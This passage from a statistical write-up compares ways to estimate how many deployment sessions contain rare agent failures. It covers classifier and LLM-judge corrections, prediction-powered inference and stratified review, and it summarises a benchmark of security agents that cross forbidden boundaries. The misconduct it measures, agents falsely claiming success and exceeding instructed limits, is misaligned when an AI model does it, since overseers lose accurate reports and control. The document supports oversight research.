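So one random review is about as useful as three labelled non-events, and the correction is worthwhile only if labelling a non-event takes less than about a third of the effort of a random review. It isn't worthwhile if a person has to spend five minutes reading each non-event, because 313,000 sessions would take about 26,000 hours. But sometimes a script can do the labelling. If the database shows that the agent finished the job, the session can't be a false success, and a developer may have hundreds of thousands of such sessions.

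A better classifier also reduces the number of labels needed. Cutting its false-positive rate from 0.2% to 0.02% reduces the 313,000 labels to about 31,000, while raising its sensitivity to 100% reduces them only to about 200,000. With a sensitivity of 80% and a true rate of 0.1%, each labelled non-event adds as much precision to the estimate as one random review once the false-positive rate falls to about 0.064%.

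The non-events that a script labels may not represent all the non-events in the log. The script supplies finished jobs, but the log also contains sessions in which the agent failed and admitted it, and the classifier may mistake those for false successes more often than it mistakes finished jobs. If it wrongly flags 0.15% of finished jobs but 0.2% of all non-events, the corrected total is too high, at 1,626, however many finished jobs the script supplies. Flor, Weiß and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, likewise require that the people used to validate a medical test represent those it will be used on.

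The other danger is that some of the supposed non-events are events. Suppose we treat every session in a large random batch as a non-event because 99.9% of them are. The classifier flags 0.2798% of the batch, the same share as in the log, so the correction subtracts every flag and returns zero. Even if only one in 2,000 of the supposed non-events is an event, the estimate falls to about 500.

### Intervals and negative estimates

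The usual 95% interval runs from about −1,460 to 3,460 in the worked population. The estimate itself can also be negative, which happens whenever the false-positive rate measured in the calibration set is higher than the log's flagged rate. Here that takes six or more false flags among the 2,000 non-events, which has a probability of about 21%.

Analysts commonly replace a negative estimate with zero, which is called truncation. This always brings the individual estimate closer to the truth, but it biases the average upward because it raises the lowest estimates without lowering the high ones. With 2,000 labelled non-events, the truncated estimates average about 1,175 instead of 1,000. A team that recalibrates every month should therefore keep negative estimates if it plans to average its results.

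Lang and Reiczigel published a better interval in 2014. They add one correct and one incorrect label to the events in the calibration set, and the same to the non-events. For a 95% interval, they also add about two flagged and two unflagged records to the log. They then apply the variance formula to the adjusted figures, shift the interval's centre slightly, and cut off any part below 0% or above 100%. The additions prevent an estimated error rate of zero when a small sample happens to contain no errors.

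In the worked population, the adjustment turns 4 false flags in 2,000 into 5 in 2,002. This moves the centre of the interval down to about 380, and after truncation it runs from 0 to about 3,140. An interval this wide is hardly informative, but it reflects the uncertainty in the estimate. If the other inputs take their expected values, the Lang–Reiczigel interval contains the true total for about 97% of calibration sets of this size, compared with about 91% for the usual interval. The method needs the number of records used to estimate each error rate, as *Standardization of ELISA protocols for serosurveys of the SARS-CoV-2 pandemic* points out for antibody tests, so a published sensitivity and specificity alone are not enough.

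Flor and colleagues compared intervals on about a million simulated data sets. The Lang–Reiczigel interval contained the true rate close to 95% of the time, much more often than the intervals from four older methods. A Bayesian method, which gives no probability to rates below zero, did about as well and never needed truncation. The simulated true rates were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so few of the data sets resembled a log with events in 0.1% of records. That is probably why only 4% of the corrected estimates fell outside the possible range, compared with 21% in the worked example.

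A negative estimate can also be a warning that the calibration set doesn't fit the log. Flor and colleagues suggest that it may then be better not to correct the estimate until someone has checked the error rates. In their example, an Australian study of the stomach bacterium *Helicobacter pylori* reported uncorrected rates by age group. Correcting them with the test's sensitivity and specificity would have given negative rates for two groups.

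### When the correction makes things worse

Correcting the count removes a bias but adds variance. Mean squared error is the variance plus the square of the bias. Fiedler reports that Greiner used a mathematical approximation and a simulation in 2003 to show that the corrected estimate can have a higher mean squared error than the uncorrected one.

In the worked population, the raw count is off by 1,798, almost entirely because of bias. With 2,000 labelled non-events, the corrected total is typically off by about 1,250. With fewer than about 970, the corrected total has a larger mean squared error than the raw count, and with 500 it is typically off by about 2,500.

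An error this large is a good reason to publish the corrected count only with an interval. A developer who reported zero events would be off by 1,000, which is closer than the correction gets with 2,000 labels. This is still not a strong argument for publishing the raw count, since the corrected count's interval at least shows how uncertain it is.

### Correcting language-model judges

Lee and colleagues brought the estimator and the Lang–Reiczigel interval to language-model judges, and added a rule for dividing a fixed number of calibration labels between events and non-events. The variance formula has one term that shrinks with m₀ and another that shrinks with m₁. For a fixed total, the variance is smallest when

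m₀ ÷ m₁ = [(1 − θ) ÷ θ] × √[Sp(1 − Sp) ÷ (Se(1 − Se))]

The true rate θ is unknown, so their rule uses the flagged rate instead and simplifies the square root:

m₀ ÷ m₁ ≈ (1 ÷ F − 1) × √[(1 − Sp) ÷ (1 − Se)]

A team labels a small pilot set, such as ten events and ten non-events, to get rough error rates, then uses the rule to divide the remaining labels. The rule is an approximation that assumes the judge is nearly always right, so that the flagged rate is close to the true rate. When events are rare, the two rates are not close. For the population in the worked example, the rule gives about 36 labeled non-events per labeled event, while the exact optimum is about 112.

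In practice, the rule does almost as well as the optimum. With 2,000 labels, the calibration part of the standard error is about 1,270 under the rule and 1,262 at the optimum. An equal split of 1,000 each would give about 1,770.

The experiments support the method for common events. In simulations with a specificity of 70%, a sensitivity of 90%, 1,000 judged items and 200 calibration labels, the 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time at every true rate tested. Intervals computed from the judge's uncorrected labels almost never contained it, except near the rate at which false positives and false negatives cancel out. The lowest nonzero true rate tested was 5%, 50 times the rate in the worked example's population.

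Lee and colleagues also used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two anonymous models. They estimated how often each of six models won, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and a random 10% of the human votes as the calibration set. The correction brought the average bias close to zero, and the intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of 100 random splits. The intervals were wide, though, spanning 18 to 27 percentage points.

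The same data contain a real case of correction doing harm. Lee and colleagues checked how often the estimates put all six models in the right order:

| Judge | Share of votes used for calibration | Right order, uncorrected | Right order, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10% | 0% | 37% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% | 7% | 40% |
| GPT-4.1 | 10% | 86% | 46% |
| GPT-4.1 | 40% | 61% | 75% |

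GPT-4.1 already ranked the models well, so with a small calibration set the correction mostly added noise. The correction helped when there were four times as many calibration votes.

Someone with a set of human labels could also estimate the rate from those labels alone. Lee and colleagues worked out when correcting the judge gives a lower variance than this, assuming a random calibration sample and an unlimited number of judged records. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Even then, the corrected estimate has lower variance only for a middle range of true rates, which is about 17% to 83% when sensitivity and specificity are 90%.

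None of the seven judges they tried on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough for the correction to do better than a direct count from the labeled sample. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier comparison task. By their formula, the correction does better for the worked classifier only when the true rate is between about 0.42% and 75%. The true rate is 0.1%, so a team with 2,000 randomly chosen labels would do better to count the events in them than to use them for this correction. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that estimators that combine the flags with a random sample in a different way have a lower variance than Rogan–Gladen.

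### A verified floor plus a corrected remainder

*ScopeBench* (Caldwell, Harley and colleagues, 2026) applied the correction to agents that test computer systems for security weaknesses. Each of its 30 tasks puts a secret code behind a boundary that the instructions forbid the agent to cross. An agent that submits the code must have crossed the boundary, so a script can verify the violation. The script verified 227 violations in 1,440 runs by eight models.

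The script misses agents that cross the boundary but don't submit the code. A judge, Claude Sonnet 5, therefore read the other 1,213 runs and flagged 331 of them. The corrected violation rate is

m + (1 − m) × (q + specificity − 1) ÷ J

where m is the share of runs with a verified violation and q is the share of the remaining runs that the judge flagged. The correction applies only to the judge's part, so no error of the judge can remove a verified violation.

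To measure the judge's error rates, an expert labelled 100 of the remaining runs, half of them flagged, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The expert confirmed 36 of the 50 flagged runs and found no violations in the other 50. Reweighted to match the proportion of flagged runs in the whole set, these labels gave a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 90.5%. Across all eight models, correcting for these error rates reduces the judge's 331 flags to about 238 violations, and the overall violation rate from 38.8% to 32.3%. For Claude Opus 4.8, the share of runs without a violation rises from 70.0% to 77.4%, and its interval widens from 57–82% to 63–91%.

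The correction gives an odd result for the model trinity-large-thinking. The judge flagged 16 of its 172 remaining runs (9.3%), slightly below the assumed false-positive rate of 9.5%, so the corrected judge rate is just below zero. The published result matches what truncating that rate to zero would give, which treats all 16 flags as false. But the judge had to cite a specific forbidden action for each flag, and 72% of the flags in the audit were right. The correction assumes that the judge has the same specificity for every model, which may be wrong here.

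An earlier calibration set shows how much the choice of non-events matters. Five people labelled its 100 runs and found violations in 74 by majority vote. The judge wrongly flagged nine of the other 26, so its specificity was only 65.4%. In eight of those nine, one or two of the five people had also seen a violation, so many of these non-events were borderline. The large share of violations in the set was not a problem in itself, but if the team had used 65.4% for the correction, the corrected judge rate would have been negative for six of the eight models.

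Caldwell and colleagues present the verified violations and the uncorrected total as their main results. They treat the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis, a check on how much a result changes under different assumptions (unrelated to a classifier's sensitivity). They warn that a single expert did the audit and that the judge's errors may vary with the model and the type of task. Treating the corrected figures as secondary seems right, given what happened with trinity-large-thinking.

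The verified floor would be useful in a deployment log too. If a script could verify 600 of the 1,000 events in the worked example, the corrected estimate of the rest would still have a standard error of about 1,250, but no calibration error could bring the estimated total below 600.

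## Correcting the count with a random sample of reviewed records

The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes that error rates measured on a calibration set also hold on the log. A developer can avoid that assumption by drawing the reviewed records at random from the log. The classifier labels every record, reviewers label the sample, and the estimate combines both sets of labels. Mozer traces the basic formula to survey statisticians writing in 1976. They often had easy-to-get data on everyone in a population, such as age from a census, but harder-to-get data on only the few people they had interviewed.

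### A fixed log and a random draw

Survey statisticians treat the log as a fixed list of records, an approach they call design-based. Whether each record contains an event and whether the classifier flagged it are both fixed, so the only randomness comes from which records the developer samples for review.

The flag is then an auxiliary variable, a quantity known for every record. Classification mistakes make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, even if the classifier's sensitivity differs between long and short sessions or its mistakes aren't independent of each other.

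The simplest way to combine flags and reviews is the difference estimator. The raw count is wrong by the number of missed events minus the number of false flags, which in the worked population is 200 − 1,998 = −1,798. The reviewed sample gives an estimate of that error. With N records in the log and n in the sample,

estimated total = flags in the log + (N ÷ n) × (missed events in the sample − false flags in the sample)

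Suppose a sample of 2,000 reviewed sessions includes six that the classifier flagged, four of which do not contain the event, and no events that the classifier missed. The estimate is then 2,798 + 500 × (0 − 4) = 798.

This estimator is unbiased. A record's error is +1 if the classifier missed an event, −1 if it raised a false flag, and 0 if it was right. A simple random sample includes each record with probability n ÷ N, so over all possible samples, the sum of the errors in the sample averages n ÷ N times their sum over the log. Multiplying this average by N ÷ n gives the log's sum, which is the number of events minus the number of flags. Adding the number of flags then gives the number of events.

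The proof holds however accurate the classifier is. If the classifier flagged every record, the formula would reduce to the estimate from the reviews alone. If it flagged each record at random with probability one half, the estimate would still average 1,000, but its standard error would be about 11,200.

The flags in the sample must be the same flags that went into the log's count. Suppose a team counts 2,798 flags in a log with 1,000 true events, then reruns a newer classifier with half the false-positive rate on the reviewed records only. The newer version would flag 1,799 records in the whole log, so the correction would subtract an average of only 1,799 − 1,000 = 799. The estimates would average 2,798 − 799 = 1,999, about twice the true total. A team can easily mix versions by accident because, as Mozer notes, companies often update their language models without notice.

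The flags also must not depend on which records the reviewers drew. If a team tunes its grader's prompt on the reviewed records, the grader will make fewer errors on them than on the rest of the log, and the correction to the count will be too small.

### How much weight to give the flags

The difference estimator counts every flag as a full event and then subtracts the false ones. Other estimators give the flags less weight. Write y for the share of reviewed records that contain the event, f for the share of reviewed records that have a flag, and F for the flagged rate in the whole log. Then all the estimators in this section have the form

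estimated rate = y + b × (F − f)

If the sample has a smaller share of flagged records than the full logs, it probably contains too few events as well, so the estimate should go up by an amount that depends on b.

| Estimator | Value of b | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews alone | 0 | N × y |
| Difference | 1 | N × (F + y − f) |
| Ratio | y ÷ f | N × F × y ÷ f |
| Regression | Least-squares slope of label on flag in the sample | N × (y + b × (F − f)) |

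The ratio estimator is the oldest of these methods. Laplace used it in 1802 to estimate the population of France, which had never had a census. He knew roughly how many births the country registered each year, and he counted both people and births in 30 parishes. That gave about 28 people per birth, which he multiplied by the national number of births. Similarly, a developer divides the number of events in the sample by the number of flags in it, then multiplies by the number of flags in the whole log.

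The estimate is unbiased for any b fixed in advance, because F − f averages zero over repeated samples. The ratio and regression estimators calculate b from the reviewed sample, so b and f vary together, which creates a bias equal to minus their covariance. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1 ÷ n and the standard error in proportion to 1 ÷ √n, so in a large sample the bias is small compared with the standard error.

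For a fixed b, the variance of the estimated rate is

[variance of the label − 2b × covariance of label and flag + b² × variance of the flag] ÷ n

With Se, Sp and θ as before, the label's variance is θ(1 − θ), the flag's variance is F(1 − F) and the covariance is θ(Se − F). Substituting each value of b gives

- reviews alone: θ(1 − θ) ÷ n
- difference: [θ(1 − Se) + (1 − θ)(1 − Sp) − (F − θ)²] ÷ n
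- ratio: [θ(1 − θ) − 2Rθ(Se − F) + R²F(1 − F)] ÷ n, where R = θ ÷ F
- regression: θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) ÷ n, where ρ is the correlation between label and flag

Sampling without replacement multiplies each of these by (1 − n ÷ N), which is 0.998 here and can be ignored. The formulas for reviews alone and for the difference estimator are exact. Those for the ratio and regression estimators treat b as if it were fixed at its long-run value, which is reasonable only in large samples. For the worked population and 2,000 reviews they give:

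| Estimator | Long-run b | Standard error of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews alone | 0 | 707 |
| Difference | 1 | 1,048 |
| Ratio | 0.357 | 627 |
| Regression | 0.286 | 621 |

### Why the difference estimator does worse than no classifier

The variance falls as b rises from zero, reaches its minimum when b equals the regression slope, and returns to its starting value at twice that slope. Setting b to 1, as the difference estimator does, therefore reduces the variance only if the slope is more than one half. For a yes/no flag, the slope is the precision minus the share of unflagged records that contain the event, here 28.59% − 0.02%. That share is tiny when events are rare, so the difference estimator has lower variance than the reviews alone only if precision exceeds roughly one half.

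Reviewers should expect to find about four false flags in the sample of 2,000 records, and the actual number typically varies by about two. Each false flag lowers the estimate by 500, so this variation alone contributes about 1,000 to the standard error. Variation in the number of missed events adds a little more.

By the same reasoning, the ratio estimator helps when the classifier's sensitivity, rather than its precision, is above roughly one half. The classifier in the worked example meets this condition, with a sensitivity of 80%.

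The regression estimator removes a share ρ² of the variance. In terms of the classifier's error rates,

ρ² = θ(Se − F)² ÷ [(1 − θ) × F(1 − F)]

When θ and F are both small, this is close to Se² × θ ÷ F. Precision is Se × θ ÷ F, so the share removed is approximately sensitivity × precision. In the worked population, the share is 0.80 × 0.286, or about 23%.

With a 23% reduction in variance, 2,000 reviews give an estimate as precise as about 2,590 reviews would without a classifier, which saves about 49 hours of reading at five minutes a session. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use the same conversion, n ÷ (1 − ρ²), and call the result the effective sample size. They predicted 83 answers in two large American surveys from people's census characteristics, and the best predictors raised the effective sample size by about 7–12%. The larger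 gain here is unsurprising, because a classifier that processes the session itself has more relevant information than a model given only someone's age and income.

Precision is again where most of the room for improvement lies:

| Classifier | Difference | Regression |
|---|---|---|
| As in the worked population | 1,048 | 621 |
| Sensitivity raised from 80% to 100% | 999 | 577 |
| False-positive rate cut from 0.2% to 0.02% | 447 | 424 |

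With the lower false-positive rate, precision is 80%, and the difference estimator does nearly as well as the regression estimator. With the original classifier, a developer who wanted a standard error of 100 would need about 71,600 reviews using the regression estimator, about 90,800 using the reviews alone, and about 180,000 using the difference estimator. These figures account for sampling without replacement.

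### Regression on a flag is post-stratification

There is a more familiar way to calculate the regression estimate when the classifier answers only yes or no. Split the log into flagged and unflagged records. Let p₁ be the share of reviewed flagged records that contain the event, and p₀ the same share for reviewed unflagged records. Then weight the two shares by the size of each group in the log:

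estimated rate = F × p₁ + (1 − F) × p₀

This is post-stratification, which means sorting the sample into groups after drawing it and reweighting the groups to match their known sizes. Pollsters do this when a sample has a larger share of old people than the population.

The post-stratified formula gives exactly the regression estimate. The least-squares line through points at flag = 0 and flag = 1 passes through the average label at each, so its slope b is p₁ − p₀. The sample's overall event share is y = f × p₁ + (1 − f) × p₀ = p₀ + f × (p₁ − p₀). Adding b × (F − f) cancels the terms in f and leaves p₀ + F × (p₁ − p₀), which is the post-stratified formula.

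The equivalence makes the estimate easy to explain without mentioning regression. If two of six reviewed flagged sessions contain the event, and so does one of 1,994 reviewed unflagged sessions, the estimated total is 2,798 × 2/6 + 997,202 × 1/1,994, or 933 + 500 = 1,433.

Post-stratification extends to classifiers with more than two outputs. *Bayesian Prediction-Powered Inference* (Hofer, Maynez and colleagues, 2024) proposes "chain rule estimates" for language-model judges that give discrete answers. For a yes/no judge, these are much the same calculation as post-stratification. The paper reports substantial improvements over the difference estimator when the judge's answers are poorly calibrated. For proportions, it uses the Jeffreys prior, the same smoothing that Williams and colleagues applied to rare categories. This prior is harmless when events are common, but in the worked population,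 the half-event it adds to the 1,994 unflagged reviews raises the estimated total by about 250. A developer counting rare events should therefore check how much of the estimate comes from the prior.

### What happens with five or six flags

A sample of 2,000 contains only 5.6 flagged sessions on average, and the estimates depend heavily on how many turn up. Here are four samples that reviewers could plausibly draw:

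| Flags in the sample | Correct flags | Missed events | Reviews alone | Difference | Ratio | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 798 | 933 | 933 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 | 1,500 | 1,298 | 1,399 | 1,433 |
| 9 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | −702 | 622 | 622 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 1,000 | 2,298 | 1,865 | 1,865 |

The difference estimate is negative in about 18% of samples.

The large-sample formulas for the ratio and regression estimators understate the standard error here. Post-stratification divides by the number of flagged records in the sample, and samples with only one or two flags raise the average of one over that number to about 0.226, compared with 1 ÷ 5.6 = 0.179. Correcting for this raises the regression estimator's standard error from 621 to about 680. The classifier then removes about 8% of the variance instead of 23%, so 2,000 reviews give the same precision as about 2,160 reviews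 without the classifier, instead of 2,590.

The ratio estimator is affected more. Its actual standard error is about 790, which is worse than ignoring the classifier, and its estimates average about 50 too high. The problem arises in samples that contain a missed event and only one or two flags. The ratio estimator multiplies the missed event by the total number of flags divided by the number in the sample, which is a large factor when the sample has so few. Regression counts the missed event among the unflagged records, where it adds 500 like any other.

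About one sample in 270 contains no flagged records. Both estimators are then undefined, and the sensible fallback is to use the reviews alone. This fallback lowers the average regression estimate by about three events. It is the only source of bias for regression on a yes/no flag, because p₁ and p₀ are unbiased whenever the sample contains both flagged and unflagged records.

The standard error calculated from the sample is even less reliable. In about two-thirds of samples, reviewers find no missed events, so the estimated variance among unflagged records is zero and the reported standard error leaves out the uncertainty about misses.

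These problems disappear as the sample grows. With 20,000 reviews, the sample contains about 56 flags, and the formula gives a standard error of 196 for regression, within about 1% of the actual figure. A team that can't review that many records can sample flagged records at a higher rate than unflagged ones, as long as it keeps track of the selection probabilities and weights the results accordingly.

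### Running the classifier on only part of the log

So far the classifier has labelled every record, which may cost too much if the classifier is a large language model. For example, the OpenAI study of deployment simulation graded about 700,000 GPT-5.4 turns rather than all of ChatGPT's traffic.

Survey statisticians call this arrangement two-phase sampling. The classifier labels a random sample of M records from the log, and reviewers read n of those M. To find the variance, treat the M records as a small log. The reviews estimate its event rate with some error, and its event rate differs by chance from that of the full log. Adding the two sources gives

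variance of the rate = variance of the label × (1 ÷ M − 1 ÷ N) + variance of the residual × (1 ÷ n − 1 ÷ M)

where the residual is a record's label minus b times its flag. If M equals N, the first term disappears. If M equals n, the second disappears, and the result is the variance of the reviews alone.

In the worked population, when the classifier runs on 100,000 sessions instead of a million, the first term contributes only about 95 events of standard error. By the large-sample formula, the regression estimator's total standard error rises from about 620 to 622, and with 10,000 sessions it reaches only about 638. The classifier's bill can therefore fall by 90% or more with almost no loss of precision, because most of the error comes from having only 2,000 reviews.

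Mozer's formula for this case uses the variance of the flags, apparently by mistake, where the derivation above uses the variance of the true labels. The two variances differ by a factor of nearly three in the worked population, but the term they appear in is small whenever M is much larger than n.

*Prediction-Powered Inference with Imputed Covariates and Nonuniform Sampling* (2025) gives a compact formula for the variance of the regression version. The variance is 1 − (1 − π) × ρ² times the variance from using the reviews alone, where π is the share of the classified records that reviewers also labelled and ρ is the correlation between the classifier's labels and the reviewers' labels. If reviewers label 2% of the classified records, using the classifier achieves 98% of the variance reduction that would be possible with unlimited classified records.

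The variance formula changes slightly if the two samples are drawn separately and none of the reviewed records are among the M. The errors of the two samples are then independent, so the variance of the estimate is the variance of the residual divided by n, plus b² times the variance of the flag divided by M.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, machine-learning researchers brought the same estimator to a new audience. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, start from a scientist with a few expensive measurements and a model that can predict many more, such as the structures of proteins. They average the predictions over a large unlabelled file and subtract the average prediction error on the labelled one, which they call the rectifier. Their 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus

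1.96 × √(variance of the prediction error ÷ n + variance of the prediction ÷ M)

which is the formula for separate draws with b = 1. Prediction-powered inference, or PPI, is now a common way to correct language-model judges.

Like the difference estimator, PPI can perform badly when the predictions are poor. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) acknowledge in *PPI++* that its intervals can be wider than those from the labelled data alone. They multiply the predictions by a tuning parameter λ, the b of this section, chosen to minimise the estimated variance. Setting λ to 0 ignores the predictions, and setting it to 1 gives PPI. They claim in the abstract that the resulting intervals "always improve on classical intervals using only the labeled data".

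Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, point out that this guarantee holds only as the number of labels becomes large. The method has to estimate λ from the same scarce labels, and errors in λ add variance. If labels and predictions both followed a normal distribution, PPI++ would beat the labels alone only when their correlation exceeded 1 ÷ √(n − 2), where n is the number of labels. With 2,000 labels, this threshold is about 0.022.

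The correlation test assumes a normal distribution, so it is unreliable for rare yes/no events. The worked classifier passes it comfortably, with a correlation of 0.48, but still doesn't improve the estimate. Mani and colleagues analyse a cross-fitted version of PPI++, which keeps the estimate unbiased by splitting the labelled sample in half, estimating λ on each half, applying each λ to the other half, and averaging the two results. In the worked population, each half would contain only 0.8 correctly flagged events on average, too few to estimate λ well. The standard error is about 754, compared with 707 for the reviews alone, and the method starts to help only at about 3,200 reviews.

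Mani and colleagues show that PPI++ without splitting is biased and that its intervals tend to be too narrow. The size of the bias depends on how λ is calculated. They divide the covariance in the sample by the variance of the predictions in the whole unlabelled file, whereas ordinary regression uses the sample's own variance. With their formula, estimates for the population in the worked example would average about 860 instead of 1,000. The typical error would be about 640, a little lower than for post-stratification, because the formula adds some bias but reduces variance. The formula may suit a team that needs one estimate, but averaging monthly figures would not remove the bias.

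### What is new in it, and what the uncertainty refers to

Mozer argues, with correct algebra, that PPI for a mean is the difference estimator and that PPI++ is the generalised regression estimator with λ in place of the regression slope. Her complaint that the PPI literature doesn't fully acknowledge this is only partly fair, because the original 2023 paper identifies its formula for a mean as the difference estimator. But the PPI++ paper's only remark on survey sampling is that the field's techniques are limited to simple quantities and do not use machine learning.

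She does credit PPI with several additions. It extends the correction from means to medians, regression coefficients and anything else that minimises a convex loss. It presents the weight on the predictions as an explicit setting, which the analyst can also use to check whether the predictions are helping. A variant called Cross-PPI handles classifiers trained on the reviewed records by predicting each record's label with a model trained without that label. PPI also comes with easy-to-use software. For the total number of events in a log, which is a mean multiplied by N, the main useful additions are Cross-PPI and the software.

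In return, Mozer recommends that PPI's users borrow post-stratification, rules for deciding which records to review, and routine checks of the errors. One check is to divide the estimator's variance by the variance from the reviews alone. For the difference estimator in the worked population, the ratio is about 2.2, so a developer would see immediately that the estimator is less precise than the reviews alone and should not be used. She also warns that a single correction can mislead if the classifier's errors differ between the groups being compared.

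The standard error also means different things in the two traditions. PPI treats the log's records as random draws from an endless stream, which statisticians call a superpopulation, and estimates the stream's underlying rate, such as how often an agent makes false claims of success. The design-based approach estimates the number of events in this particular log, such as how many of September's sessions ended in a false claim of success.

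If reviewers read all million sessions and made no mistakes, they would know September's total exactly. The same count of 1,000 would still have a standard error of about 32 as an estimate of the agent's underlying rate per million, because another million sessions from the same stream would contain a slightly different number of events. With 2,000 reviews, the distinction hardly matters, since the regression formula gives a standard error of about 620 for the log and 621 for the stream. The design-based approach also avoids treating the records as independent draws, which is a stronger assumption than it sounds.

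### Comparing the estimators

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* uses mathematical results and a simulation to compare these methods with Rogan–Gladen and two more estimators. Of these two, maximum likelihood finds the true rate, sensitivity and specificity that make the observed labels most probable. The other replaces each flag with the expected true label given that flag, averages these values over all the records, and adds the average remaining error among the reviewed ones. It is based on the efficient influence function, which is used to find the lowest variance that any well-behaved estimator can reach in large samples without further assumptions.

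The paper proves that, with yes/no labels, the efficient estimator, maximum likelihood and optimally tuned PPI++ all have the same large-sample variance. Ordinary PPI has a higher variance, and Rogan–Gladen has the highest unless the judge is perfect. The expected label is p₁ given a flag and p₀ given no flag, so the efficient estimator is the same as post-stratification. Maximum likelihood is also the same as post-stratification whenever its solution is not at the edge of the possible range, which helps explain why the variances are equal.

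The methods rank in the same order in the worked population. If a developer used the 2,000 random reviews as a calibration set for Rogan–Gladen, the large-sample standard error would be about 1,300, compared with 1,048 for PPI and 621 for the efficient methods. The developer also could not measure sensitivity in the 13.5% of samples that contain no events.

The simulation generated sets of 2,000 records with true rates of 10%, 20% and so on up to 90%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 60%, 70% or 80%, and a random 1%, 5% or 10% of the records had human labels, or about 20, 100 or 200. For every combination, the study produced 1,000 data sets and checked how often each method's 90% interval contained the true rate. It reports detailed results for judges whose sensitivity and specificity were equal:

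| Method | Coverage of 90% intervals | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's rate, uncorrected | Far too low, except near a true rate of 50% | Not compared |
| Rogan–Gladen | Too high with few labels | About 10 times the narrowest with a 60% judge |
| PPI | Close to 90% | Wider than PPI++ |
| PPI++ and efficient influence function | Close to 90% | Narrowest, typically 35–55% narrower than PPI |
| Maximum likelihood | Close to 90% | Slightly wider than the narrowest |

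Since maximum likelihood and post-stratification normally give the same estimate, the slightly wider intervals probably come from how the study calculated the variance.

The simulation doesn't include the most natural baseline, which is to use the human labels alone. For a judge with 60% sensitivity and specificity and a true rate of 50%, ρ² is 4%. Even with 200 labels, the best methods' intervals would be only about 2% narrower than intervals from those labels alone. PPI with a poor judge gives wider intervals than the labels alone, and most of the best methods' large improvement over PPI comes from avoiding that extra width.

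The same omission affects the paper's test on real votes from Chatbot Arena. The test covered three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, with between 414 and 494 votes each, and used a random 10% of the votes as labels. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 were the judges. Over 1,000 random splits, PPI++, maximum likelihood and the efficient estimator had close to 90% coverage, with average widths of 0.27 to 0.30. PPI's intervals were 0.35 to 0.44 wide, and Rogan–Gladen's were 0.76 to 0.96, most of the range from 0 to 1. But by the standard formula, 41 to 49 human votes alone would give widths of about 0.24 to 0.26, so the judges do not appear to have helped on these data.

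A further simulation tested classifiers that return a grade instead of yes or no, with a continuous quantity to estimate. Every corrected method kept its coverage. When the true average rose unevenly from one grade to the next, estimating the average separately for each grade gave narrower intervals than using a single slope across all grades. A developer with a classifier score can do the same by post-stratifying on bands of the score, if each band contains enough reviewed records.

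For rare events, there is better evidence for how the methods rank than for how often their intervals contain the true rate. The lowest true rate in the yes/no simulation was 10%, a hundred times the rate in the worked example, and no judge had a specificity above 80%. The intervals also used a logit transformation, which keeps them between 0 and 100% but is undefined when the estimate is exactly zero. With 2,000 reviews in the worked example, post-stratification gives an estimate of zero about 13.5% of the time.

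## Using classifier scores to choose which records to review

In the worked population, flagged sessions hold 800 of the 1,000 events, but a plain random sample of 2,000 sessions contains only about six of them. Reviewers therefore spend nearly all their time on sessions that almost certainly contain no events. They can instead review flagged sessions at a higher rate than unflagged ones, then weight each reviewed session to correct for the unequal rates. With the same 2,000 reviews, this cuts the standard error of the estimated total number of events from 707 to about 343.

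### Weighting by inclusion probability

Suppose reviewers read a random sample of 164 of the 2,798 flagged sessions and another of 1,836 of the 997,202 unflagged ones. The inclusion probability is then 5.86% for a flagged session and 0.184% for an unflagged one, so each reviewed flagged session represents about 17 flagged sessions, and each reviewed unflagged session represents about 543 unflagged ones. If reviewers find 47 events in the flagged sample and one in the unflagged sample, the estimated total is 47 × 17.06 + 1 × 543.1, or about 1,345.

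This is the Horvitz–Thompson estimator, named after two statisticians who published it in 1952:

estimated total = sum over reviewed records of (label ÷ inclusion probability)

The label is 1 if the record contains the event and 0 if it doesn't. A record that contains the event and has inclusion probability π adds 1 ÷ π to the estimate if reviewers draw it, which happens with probability π, and otherwise adds nothing. Its average contribution is therefore π × (1 ÷ π) = 1. Records without the event always contribute zero, so on average the estimate equals the number of records that contain the event, and the estimator is unbiased. This holds for any inclusion probabilities above zero, even ones based on a bad classifier.

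A record with an inclusion probability of zero never contributes to the estimate. If reviewers read all 2,798 flagged sessions and no others, they would count exactly 800 events every time and miss the other 200. Their standard error would be zero, and they couldn't detect the undercount from their data.

Very small inclusion probabilities cause a different problem, a large standard error. If only 20 of the reviews went to unflagged sessions, each would represent almost 50,000 sessions. Reviewers would find a missed event in about one in 250 such samples of 20, and the estimate would then jump by almost 50,000. The estimates would still average 1,000, but their standard error would be more than 3,000.

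An older formula, the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator of 1943, applies when reviewers draw records one at a time and put each back before the next draw. Write p for a record's chance of selection on any one draw. Then

estimated total = average over the draws of (label ÷ p)

Each draw selects a given record with probability p and returns its label divided by p. The expected value of a draw is therefore the sum of the labels over all records, so each draw is an unbiased estimate of the total. Because the draws are independent, the variance of the average of m draws can be estimated as the sum of the squared differences between each result and the average, divided by m(m − 1).

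This method is simple, but it can draw the same record twice, and reading a record again adds no information. At the rates above, about five of the 164 flagged draws would be repeats.

### How many reviews each group should get

Survey statisticians call the groups strata and the method stratified sampling. The best split of the reviews follows from the variance. If a stratum has N records and labels with standard deviation S, and reviewers read n of its records, its estimated number of events has variance

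N² × S² × (1 ÷ n − 1 ÷ N)

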